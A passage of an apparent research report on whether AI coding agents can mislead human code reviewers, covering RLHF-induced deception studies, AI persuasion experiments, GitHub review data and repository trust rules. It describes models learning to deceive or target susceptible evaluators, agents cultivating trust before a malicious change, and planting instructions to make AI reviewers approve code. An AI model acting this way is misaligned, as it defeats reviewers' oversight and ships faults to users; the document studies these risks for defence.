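The author could not reply to the reviewer in any of the controlled experiments. Participants read a description, a label or a comment and then made their decision. The Minnesota researchers did write back to maintainers, but they say they did so to point out the flaw, not to defend the patch. Rahman and colleagues compare eight earlier studies of trust in AI-generated code and its review, and none has an AI author arguing with a human reviewer. *Exploring Social Signals in Code Review*, an eye-tracking study, comes a little closer to putting pressure on reviewers because it varies how urgent a change appears and how experienced its author is, but reviewers still get no response to their objections.

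The experiments therefore give some idea of how often reviewers notice a fault, but hardly any of how often they stand by their objection afterwards. The second rate was the one that mattered at Fedora, because the maintainer had objected to the wrong fix before merging it. Reviewers who find a fault unaided might defend the finding stubbornly, or they might doubt it, as Demir did, once a confident author explains why the fault is harmless.

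Researchers could test this without writing any malware. They could give reviewers both sound and faulty changes, ask them to record their objections, and then have an AI author reply to some reviewers but not others. The experiment would need sound changes because reviewers also raise mistaken objections, and an author who corrects those helps the project. The key measure for oversight would be the share of reviewers who correctly recorded a fault and then approved the change anyway.

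## Experiments on persuasion: whether AI systems can win people over to wrong answers

Researchers have had AI systems argue with people thousands of times, mostly about politics and quiz questions rather than code. Their experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. There is good evidence that AI models can persuade people, even of things that are false. There is reasonable evidence that some kinds of training make a model's errors more convincing, although the best-known experiment has serious faults. There is very little evidence that coding agents now in use have learned to win over reviewers.

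### How training can reward a convincing error

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the main model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers want correct answers, while the training reinforces whatever earns the reward. Correct answers usually do earn it, but when a wrong answer wins approval, training reinforces that answer too. A model can therefore learn to deceive people without anyone telling it to.

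Suppose a model writes a function to check whether a year is a leap year, and the function answers yes for every year divisible by four. The person rating it tries 2024 and gets yes, then tries 2023 and gets no. Both answers are right, so the program earns the full reward, the same as a correct program would. But it gives the wrong answer for 2100, which is divisible by four but is not a leap year.

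An example with invented figures shows how this affects a reviewer. At first, 40% of the model's programs are right, 10% are wrong but pass the rater's tests, and 50% fail them. Training then eliminates the failing programs and increases the other two kinds in proportion, which leaves 80% right and 20% wrong. The model is now right twice as often, but the rater's tests, which used to catch 50 of every 60 wrong programs, catch none, because the only errors left are the ones they miss. If convincing errors are easier to learn than right answers, the model may not improve at all. Security flaws can survive in the same way because, as *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) notes, passing the tests is a strictly weaker standard than removing a vulnerability.

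### Wen's experiment and its critics

Wen's team tested this on people. In the programming half, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's solution to an algorithm puzzle was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers approximated human approval by rewarding the model for passing each puzzle's two simplest tests. In the other half, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage.

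| Task and reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin.

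The trained programming model wrote denser code with fewer separate functions. The ten student evaluators found it hard to follow and relied on testing instead, but some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests they wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators tried but only 26.8% of the puzzle's full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its error was easy to find because the code was clearer. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Nine of the ten did worse on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, which is only just statistically significant.

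Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to build on this work and found problems in its code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training software had cut the passages so short that the answers to 86–88% of the questions could no longer be found in them. The reward model was given no passage at all. The model being trained could therefore learn to give answers that sounded right, but had little chance of learning to give correct ones. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model in one of the two question-answering setups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human study.

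Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, that truncating text is common in training and that real judges lack the time to check long documents. The second point is only partly convincing, because a hurried judge can still look something up, whereas this reward model had nothing to look at. But a reviewer who approves a pull request based only on its description is in nearly the same position as the reward model. The question-answering result is therefore weak evidence about well-run training, though it shows what can happen when the approver never sees the work itself.

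The programming result, which matters more for code review, has withstood criticism better. The software cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that training, so the question is still open. The result also rests on ten students and a reward based on two easy tests. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding actual correctness made the models more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that better tests would remove much of the problem.

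### Other evidence about training on approval

The critics don't dispute that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and one of them had already demonstrated it in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. If a coding agent learned to tell reviewers apart in the same way, a careful maintainer who checked its conduct would find nothing wrong, because the agent would misbehave only with less careful maintainers.

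Training can also make a model's language misleading without any outright lie. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made evaluators more satisfied with a model's answers. In a test with a marketplace scenario, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. A pull request description could palter by accurately listing nine harmless edits and leaving out a harmful tenth.

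A related problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, but the company had changed several things at once and can't attribute the flattery to the ratings alone. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because trial users liked it, then began withdrawing it within days. Flattering users is much simpler than defending a faulty program, but the case shows that approval from many people can outweigh a few correct objections.

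One remedy is to train models to be truthful, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers would have to define truth and might accidentally reward subtler deception. This is less of a problem for code, because developers can at least run tests that the model has never seen.

### Arguments with strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. In three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included world championship debaters and professional canvassers, who prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

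On a 100-point scale, AI shifted people's agreement roughly four to six points more than each group of experts did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly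 tell when claims were false, as the share of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other party had made things up.

The agent at Fedora may also have worn its maintainer down with the volume of its claims. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check each claim against the code, checking 37 claims would take 74 minutes, and 12 would take 24. A reviewer who doesn't have 74 minutes has to take most of the claims on trust or end the discussion.

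The effect faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That is reassuring about elections but much less so about code review, because a maintainer needs to believe the author only until the code is merged. If the maintainer changes their mind later, that doesn't remove the code from users' machines.

Experiments on policy positions can't show how often AI wins people over to wrong answers, because policy questions have no agreed right answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions. People were paid for correct answers while a partner, either an AI or a person with a bonus at stake, argued for one of two options. They chose the wrong option 46% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did. Some would have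 chosen it anyway, so these figures overstate how many people were persuaded, but the deceptive arguments did reduce people's accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and current models may well be more persuasive.

The participants in Liu's quiz could not look anything up, but they knew their partner's input might be unhelpful. Most still avoided the wrong answer, so many people evidently resist a fluent argument when they have money at stake.

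### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot had much less influence when it had to fit its arguments into people's everyday use of it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and had people use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups. In one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

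The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

One reason was that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the message. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though, because even among those who did see it, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212. Even so, people rated the chatbot as more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

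The first obstacle doesn't arise in code review, where an author doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up because the reviewer has opened the page to decide about the change. The open conversation is therefore the closer comparison for an argument over a single pull request. The covert result is more relevant to a coding assistant that tries to shift a programmer's general views through passing remarks, and it is mildly reassuring in that case.

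### From opinions to code

The best reason to doubt that these results carry over to code review is that a reviewer can run the code. A programmer can enter 2100 into a faulty leap-year function and see it fail, whereas people in the political experiments couldn't test a basic income policy during a 14-minute chat. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked with AI-written code that sometimes contained deliberately planted bugs, and about 90% of their 2,636 sessions succeeded. But those bugs were mostly small mistakes in short exercises, and the students were trying to get the code working, which gave them a reason to test it. Another reason for doubt is that maintainers know their own projects, while the people in the political experiments had no special knowledge of the subject. The effects in those experiments are also averages. A shift of a few points could sway an undecided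 reviewer but would hardly affect one who has just found malware.

However, being able to check something helps only if the reviewer checks it and chooses the right test. The students in Wen's study could run every program, had a cash incentive to judge correctly and had no other work waiting. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs from the trained model, even though it didn't argue with them. A maintainer with 20 open pull requests has less time and more reason to rely on the author's explanation, particularly for faults that no quick test would reveal. Even Sinan Can Demir came to doubt his own finding of malware.

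AI persuasion probably works less well on code than on politics when the reviewer has found a specific fault and can demonstrate it. It perhaps works about as well when the reviewer can't quickly test the point in dispute, such as whether a design is safe or a risk acceptable. The Fedora dispute may have been of the second type. None of the persuasion experiments measured either case, so this is a judgement about which differences between code and politics matter most.

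### Earned trust is a different thing

A contributor can gain a reviewer's trust without winning an argument. Jia Tan's useful patches to xz only had to change Lasse Collin's opinion of Jia Tan. None of these experiments measured whether people check someone's work less once they trust them.

Velez and colleagues come closest to testing earned trust, because their participants used the chatbot for weeks before it tried to persuade anyone. But average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, so the experiment created little trust to exploit. People who trusted the platform shifted their views more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be chance. The weak effect of covert persuasion is evidence only about passing remarks on politics. Testing earned trust would require seeing whether people stopped checking answers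 after weeks of good ones, and then slipping in a bad one.

In Liu's quiz, the AI's influence declined over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. But the AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had the chance to learn that it was unreliable. Someone cultivating a reviewer would be right 50 times before being wrong once. The decline shows that people can withdraw trust from a bad adviser, but this doesn't protect them from an adviser who has behaved well so far.

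Ordinary training also might not teach an agent to build reviewers' trust over time. If training rewards each task separately, it can reinforce a misleading description that gets one change approved, but it can't directly reinforce ten honest changes for making an eleventh easier to pass, because the reward for the eleventh doesn't count toward the first ten. An agent rewarded only by automated tests has no reviewer to please. An agent might still arrive at the strategy by reasoning, or from the many published accounts of the xz backdoor. GPT-6 Astra sometimes sent harmless contributions before a malicious one in AISI's simulations, but AISI did not trace this to the model's training.

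Stronger evidence would be an agent that behaved differently once reviewers stopped reading closely. Training records could also show a reward based on a long series of changes to one project. A company would create such a reward if it trained its agents on how many of their pull requests the same maintainers merged over several months, even if it only wanted agents that people liked working with.

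## Records and surveys: how agent-written changes are reviewed in practice

GitHub keeps the comments, approvals and merges of reviewers who are mostly doing their ordinary work, whereas the people in the persuasion experiments knew they were taking part in a study. Agents have now opened enough pull requests for researchers to compare how people treat agents' code with how they treat each other's. These records cover far more changes than any experiment, but nobody planted the faults in those changes, so researchers usually can't tell which ones a reviewer should have rejected. The records are therefore most useful for estimating how often anyone reads a change.

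### How often a person visibly reviews an agent's code

Duma and colleagues took their sample from AIDev, a public collection of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests, and included only repositories with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks). Agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests in the sample. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and 23% had reviews only from AI agents. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

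Much of the apparent neglect of agents' code in those totals comes from which repositories the agents were working in. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the collection, people took part about equally often whether an agent or a human had written the code.

| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
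| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviews only from AI agents | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |

About 24,000 agent-written pull requests were outside the shared repositories, and 74% of them had no recorded review. Many may belong to one-person projects whose owner has no colleague to review the changes, though the study did not test this.

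In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests gave an instruction to an AI agent, such as to run the tests or fix the formatting, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Across all the agents' pull requests, the share was 28%. Duma's team distinguishes this steering from reviewing the code, but the two can overlap. The team sorted comments with a program that looked for an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix". A reviewer who told an agent to fix a missing safety check would have read and judged the code, yet the program could count the comment as steering. The comments it counted as human review also include "thanks" and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

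Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 conversations that began with a reviewer's comment on a particular block of code. The conversations came from 300 open-source projects and dated from 2022 to November 2025. A person started a review of an agent's code in only 6,519 of them. Those conversations had 11.8% more comments than the ones in which people reviewed human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments. The difference is roughly one extra comment in every five conversations.

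The extra comments could mean that people scrutinise agents more closely, or only that agents are tiresome to deal with. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the reviewer then found out that it couldn't create one. Zhong's team also reports that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code ended in a related change after the reviewer's opening comments, compared with 17.5% for agent-written code. This gap doesn't show that agents ignore their reviewers, because two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued past that point with a reply from the agent. Among the conversations that did end there, about half in each group led to a change.

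Questions about the purpose or reasoning behind a change made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code but only 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers who ask an agent fewer questions give it fewer chances to persuade them, but they may also understand its code less well.

An AI reviewer may not provide a second opinion either. In 94% of the 928 conversations in Zhong's collection where an agent started a review of agent-written code, the agent was reviewing its own work.

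### What approvals and silence leave out

At Bashi AI, the London startup where agents had submitted the only valid approval on 27% of recent merges, the other approvals are also hard to interpret. One of the two engineers who gave them told Manji that review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line," the engineer wrote. Manji manages both engineers, which may have made them more guarded, but this answer does not especially flatter the engineer who gave it.

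On 14 October 2026, one engineer at the company approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes. Together they changed 1,325 lines in 56 files, and each approval came with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer may have read everything beforehand, or agents may have done most of the reading and writing. The reviews don't show how much a person read, although an outsider would naturally take their detail as proof of care.

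An approval can even be recorded without the reviewer's objection. Two days later, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix.

A lack of comments is just as ambiguous. Duma's team counted every pull request without review comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't identify silent readers from the records. If Ben had approved Ana's invoice fix without asking her anything, the fix would have counted as unreviewed.

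Estimates of how often pull requests go without human review can vary widely with the counting method. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed a different collection of GitHub projects and found no human review on about 14% of merged human-written pull requests. Duma found no visible human reviewer on 69% of human-written pull requests. The two figures are not directly comparable because only Agarwal's is limited to merged changes, but approvals without comments probably account for a good part of the gap.

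Researchers also have to decide whether the person who asked the agent for a change counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. In Agarwal's data, that person was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the matching figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets independent review more often than people's code if this person counts as a reviewer, and less often if they count as the author. Either choice is defensible, because the person did not write the code and may read it with fresh eyes, but also wants the change and may have spent an hour prompting the agent to produce it.

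### Whether reviewers relax over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a field measurement of whether cultivating a reviewer works. It compares the early and later reviews of 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The 11,429 reviews span about seven months of 2025.

These reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same repositories, among reviewers who handled both kinds of code, fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

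Yu's team considers three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code deserves more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or approving may have become a habit. The researchers favour habit combined with workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers read as carefully as before.

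The data do not include the quality of the code over those months. The agents received updates during 2025, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. However, the number of reviews a person had already done predicted approval better than the date did, whereas better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. But experienced reviewers may have become better at telling agents what they wanted, and so received changes that deserved approval.

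Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points for OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Cognition AI's Devin. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, people extend the trust they gain from one agent's good work to other agents, and an attacker could benefit from that trust without doing any good work first.

Agarwal's team found a seemingly opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in its data had no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen close to the 14% for human-written ones. Both results can be right, because Agarwal's team measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu's measured what reviewers did once they had started. Projects may have begun reviewing agents' code more consistently while individual reviewers became quicker to approve it.

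### What reviewers say they do

In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they needed more evidence to approve an AI-authored change than a human-authored one, 27.6% said they needed about the same amount, and 11.3% said they needed less. The survey also asked what they would do if part of a change was "probably not wrong" but they had no time to verify it. In that case, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change and 19.4% would block a human-authored one. Only 5.5% would approve the AI-authored change and note their doubt, compared with 19.8% for a human colleague's change.

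Respondents also said they would rely on different evidence for AI-written and human-written code. For human-written code, the most common reason to feel confident approving was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-written code, it was having personally reasoned through all the critical cases (55.2%, compared with 28.5% for human-written code). To check difficult logic, 70.9% would ask a human author for clarification, but only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted the AI. "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," one respondent wrote. Reviewers who actually worked this way would be hard to persuade to approve a bad change.

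*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and 55% struggled with large changes or changes to many files. Only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not a challenge. Still, 52% reported carefully reviewing most or all of the code their agents wrote.

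Rahman's respondents described similar problems in their own words. Among the 158 who explained why AI-authored changes are harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 27% mentioned the size or number of changes. The most common complaint, from 41%, was that the AI didn't know the project's history and unwritten rules. A reviewer can't find the faults this causes by reading the changed lines alone.

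Neither survey used a random sample. Rahman's team drew on nearly 3,900 public email addresses, also advertised on LinkedIn, and received 261 responses, so people with strong views on AI code are probably overrepresented. Wu's team offered six dollars and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. The surveys are better evidence of what troubles reviewers than of how many behave in a particular way.

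### Why the surveys and the records differ

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI, but the records show many agent-written changes with no visible human review. Both can be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that people read 80% of changes, notice the fault in half of the bad ones they read, and refuse 70% of those. Then agents arrive, and people read only 40% of changes but refuse 90% of the faults they notice:

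0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28% of bad changes stopped before

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18% stopped after

In this example, the project is less safe even though every reviewer has become stricter. A survey that asks people how they review would show only that they had become stricter.

Timing probably explains part of the difference too. The AIDev reviews that Yu's team studied come from the first seven months of 2025, when agents' pull requests were still new, whereas both surveys date from 2026. Agarwal's team found a fall in unreviewed merges, which fits this explanation. Repeating Duma's count on pull requests from late 2026 would test it.

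Some of the unreviewed changes were also never merged. Duma's figures include unmerged pull requests, and in the smaller comparison in *Merged, Not Measured*, projects merged only 12% of the agents' pull requests that lacked someone else's approval. Ignoring a pull request is the easiest way to refuse it. The same 239 practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) said that they tend to defer or reject an AI-authored change when it lacks a clear purpose, a limited scope or a responsible owner. Researchers could separate neglect from refusal by reporting what happened to each unreviewed change. Refusal can't fully explain the missing reviews, though, because more than half of the agents' *merged* changes in Agarwal's data had no human review in mid-2025.

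The person who asked for the change may have read it in an editor while working with the agent, before the pull request existed, and GitHub would have no record of that reading. Or they may have glanced at a summary and merged the change. If developers agreed, editing tools could record how long each file was on screen. Such records would not prove that anyone understood the code, but they could identify changes that nobody had opened.

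People may also be less strict than they say. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, putting an AI label on a proposed revision had no detectable effect on whether reviewers accepted it. In Yu's data, reviewers were approving agents' pull requests about ten percentage points more often than people's by June 2025. Linking each person's survey answers to their review history would test this directly. Rahman's team invited some of its respondents because they appeared in AIDev, so part of that history is already public.

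Timing, ignored pull requests and the kinds of project in which agents work seem enough to explain much of the headline difference, but they don't show that the reviews that do take place are any good. To find out, independent experts would have to re-examine a random sample of approved changes from different months. If the share with serious faults stayed level while reviewers commented less, the reviewers' growing trust would be justified. If that share rose, Yu's explanation that habit is the cause would look much stronger.

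### The growing load

In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Salesforce engineers Appajodu and Boyapati write that the company's code volume grew by about 30% as AI tools spread, and that pull requests often exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. They are describing their own company's problem and give no data that outsiders can check. Yu's team offers some independent support. The median time from an agent opening a pull request to a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in people's early reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Most of that time is spent waiting rather than reading, and changes in when agents submit their work could also have lengthened it.

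Agent-written submissions may make it harder for people who have never used an agent to get their changes accepted. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Afroz and colleagues followed 294 repositories and estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Overloaded maintainers may be turning away honest newcomers along with careless AI submissions, although worse submissions could explain part of the drop.

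Heavy review loads matter because a tired reviewer is easier to persuade and may raise no objections at all. In the discussions that Agarwal's team collected, practitioners repeatedly describe falling attention, which psychologists have also found in monotonous tasks. One practitioner writes of an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review in a single work cycle, and says that such people are "skimming, not reading".

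### Approving what an agent does

Developers also approve actions while an agent is working. The agent stops and asks for permission to run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service, and the developer allows or refuses it. Running a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without changing the final code. Whoever reviews the pull request later may therefore be unable to see what the developer allowed.

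Wu's team asked how often people approved seven types of action without looking closely. Of the respondents, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected tools. These figures count people rather than requests and rely on memory, so they don't measure what proportion of requests people approve.

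Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Looking at the diff seemed to help more. Developers who looked at it were less likely to approve several of the most sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

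Knowing about the risks didn't make people more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. People working on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did. Wu's team can't say why, but developers may rely on other protections or may have grown used to approving requests.

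Developers who carefully approve fewer actions may still be watching the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often let it act without asking but also interrupted it more often. Stepping in when something looks wrong may be a better use of attention than answering every request, but the developer has to notice the problem in time. Only 20% of the respondents kept a log of agents' actions that they could check afterwards.

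### Whether a person should remain the gate

Many practitioners say they can't review agent-written code properly, and they disagree about what to do about it. Agarwal's team gathered more than 38,000 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used AI models to sort a sample of 3,100 by the claims they made, and mapped the competing arguments by hand. The map shows which arguments people make but not how many people agree with them, and enthusiasts and companies with something to sell probably write more than their share.

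Those who want to drop compulsory human review say that at this volume it is done mostly for show. Monperrus adds that developers at large companies already spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and argues that agents can check every change without getting tired. Some companies have acted on similar reasoning. Cloudflare reports that its AI reviewers approve clean code and block merges over serious problems, and Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a group of specialised agents that do the same job. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* confirms that the company has also cut back human review, but O'Reilly reports that Anthropic still expects its engineers to understand every line an agent writes, at least for now.

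These accounts don't include the measurements needed to judge whether the new arrangement is safer. Anthropic says that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. That share reflects how much the AI comments, but it doesn't measure how many faults reviewers miss or what people still read. Zhong's team found that open-source projects adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. Developers may find it easier to ignore a machine, so this difference doesn't prove that the AI's suggestions were worse.

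In the material Agarwal's team collected, defenders of human review argue that it does more than catch faults. They warn that if nobody has read the code closely, nobody on the team owns it or can repair it in an emergency. Skimming could also make future reviews worse, because people learn to review by reading carefully and by writing code themselves. That effect on reviewers' skills is plausible, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis, and testing it would require following teams for years.

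The case for replacing human reviewers with AI is weakest when the code's author is hostile. Monperrus concedes that an attacker could plant instructions in the code to make an AI reviewer approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence. Mythos 5 tried something similar in several of AISI's July runs. The paper suggests protections such as specialised security models and requiring several different AI reviewers to agree, but these might work better against honest mistakes than against an author who has prepared for them all. Planted instructions of this kind don't work on human reviewers, but the Fedora and myNetwork cases showed that people can be worn down or made to doubt themselves.

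The two engineers at Bashi AI both told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values, and had added little when they only read it. That is a reason to question an assumption behind much of the dispute, that reviewing means reading the changed lines. On one agent-built pull request, CI had passed, but when an engineer ran the same test five times, it failed three times. The team fixed the problem before merging.

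## Permission rules: on what grounds repositories trust a contributor

Before a reviewer opens a diff, the project has already decided who may submit changes and whose approval counts. Its policies and settings record these decisions and show what it accepts as a reason to trust someone. Most of the rules date from a time when useful work took effort and a second opinion came from another person. An agent can now produce the work in minutes and give the second opinion itself by posing as someone else.

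### A record of good work

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, grants commit access on merit. Contributors send patches, answer questions and join discussions until a project's existing members vote to make them committers. The foundation holds that merit doesn't expire, so committers can keep the role after they stop contributing.

Such a vote shows that someone can do the work and cooperate with others, but not why they are doing it. Jia Tan, who sent useful patches to xz for more than a year before gaining commit access, might well have passed one. A permanent role also doesn't confirm that the person using an account today is the one who earned it.

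Good work is weaker evidence of good intentions when it takes almost no effort. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, June 2026) describes three pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the corrections for someone who had done almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018. They were harmless and correct, but Neil, a maintainer, closed all three pull requests without comment, suspecting that this person mainly wanted to appear on the project's list of contributors.

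Neil admits that this may have been unreasonable, and many honest contributors do start by fixing spelling mistakes. But Jia Tan's first patch to xz, which added a settings file for text editors, was just as minor. A maintainer who rejects such patches loses a few typo fixes but avoids giving a stranger a track record that others may rely on. Neil's test was whether a contribution made the project meaningfully better. A meaningful improvement is harder to fake than a count of merged changes, although GPT-6 Astra and its successors can presumably write substantial improvements too.

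### Vouching and verified identity

Debian relies partly on knowing who its developers are. It accepts a package only if someone has signed it with a cryptographic key on the project's keyring, its list of trusted keys. Before an applicant can become a Debian developer, existing developers must confirm that the applicant owns the key they present, traditionally by meeting the applicant and checking an identity document. Another developer has to recommend the applicant, and the project tests the applicant's skills and knowledge of its rules.

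This makes it harder to invent supporters, because someone would have to show a face and a passport for each one. "Lena Brandt" could not have joined the keyring as easily as she joined GitHub. However, confirming someone's identity doesn't show that they have good intentions, and someone else could steal their key. The keyring also didn't keep the xz backdoor out of Debian's pre-release versions, because the malicious code came from the xz project and Debian's developers packaged it in good faith.

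The Linux kernel uses a chain of personal trust. A contributor sends a patch to the maintainer of one part of the kernel, such as networking, who passes accepted patches up the chain to Linus Torvalds. Torvalds can't know thousands of contributors, but he knows the maintainers who send him patches, and they risk their standing with him if they pass on bad code. People further up the chain usually look more at who sent a set of patches than at each line, so the kernel relies heavily on the first maintainer's review. The kernel project asks contributors for a known identity, but the University of Minnesota researchers submitted their flawed patches under false names.

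In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a simple vouching tool that any project can use. People can't contribute until someone vouches for them, and a project can "denounce" bad contributors to block them (Willison, 2026, *7th February 2026*). Hashimoto explains in *Vouch* (as mitchellh) that the effort of understanding a project and preparing a change used to filter out most unqualified people, and that AI tools have removed this filter. Each project decides whom to vouch for and which activities require vouching. The software can automatically close pull requests from people who haven't been vouched for.

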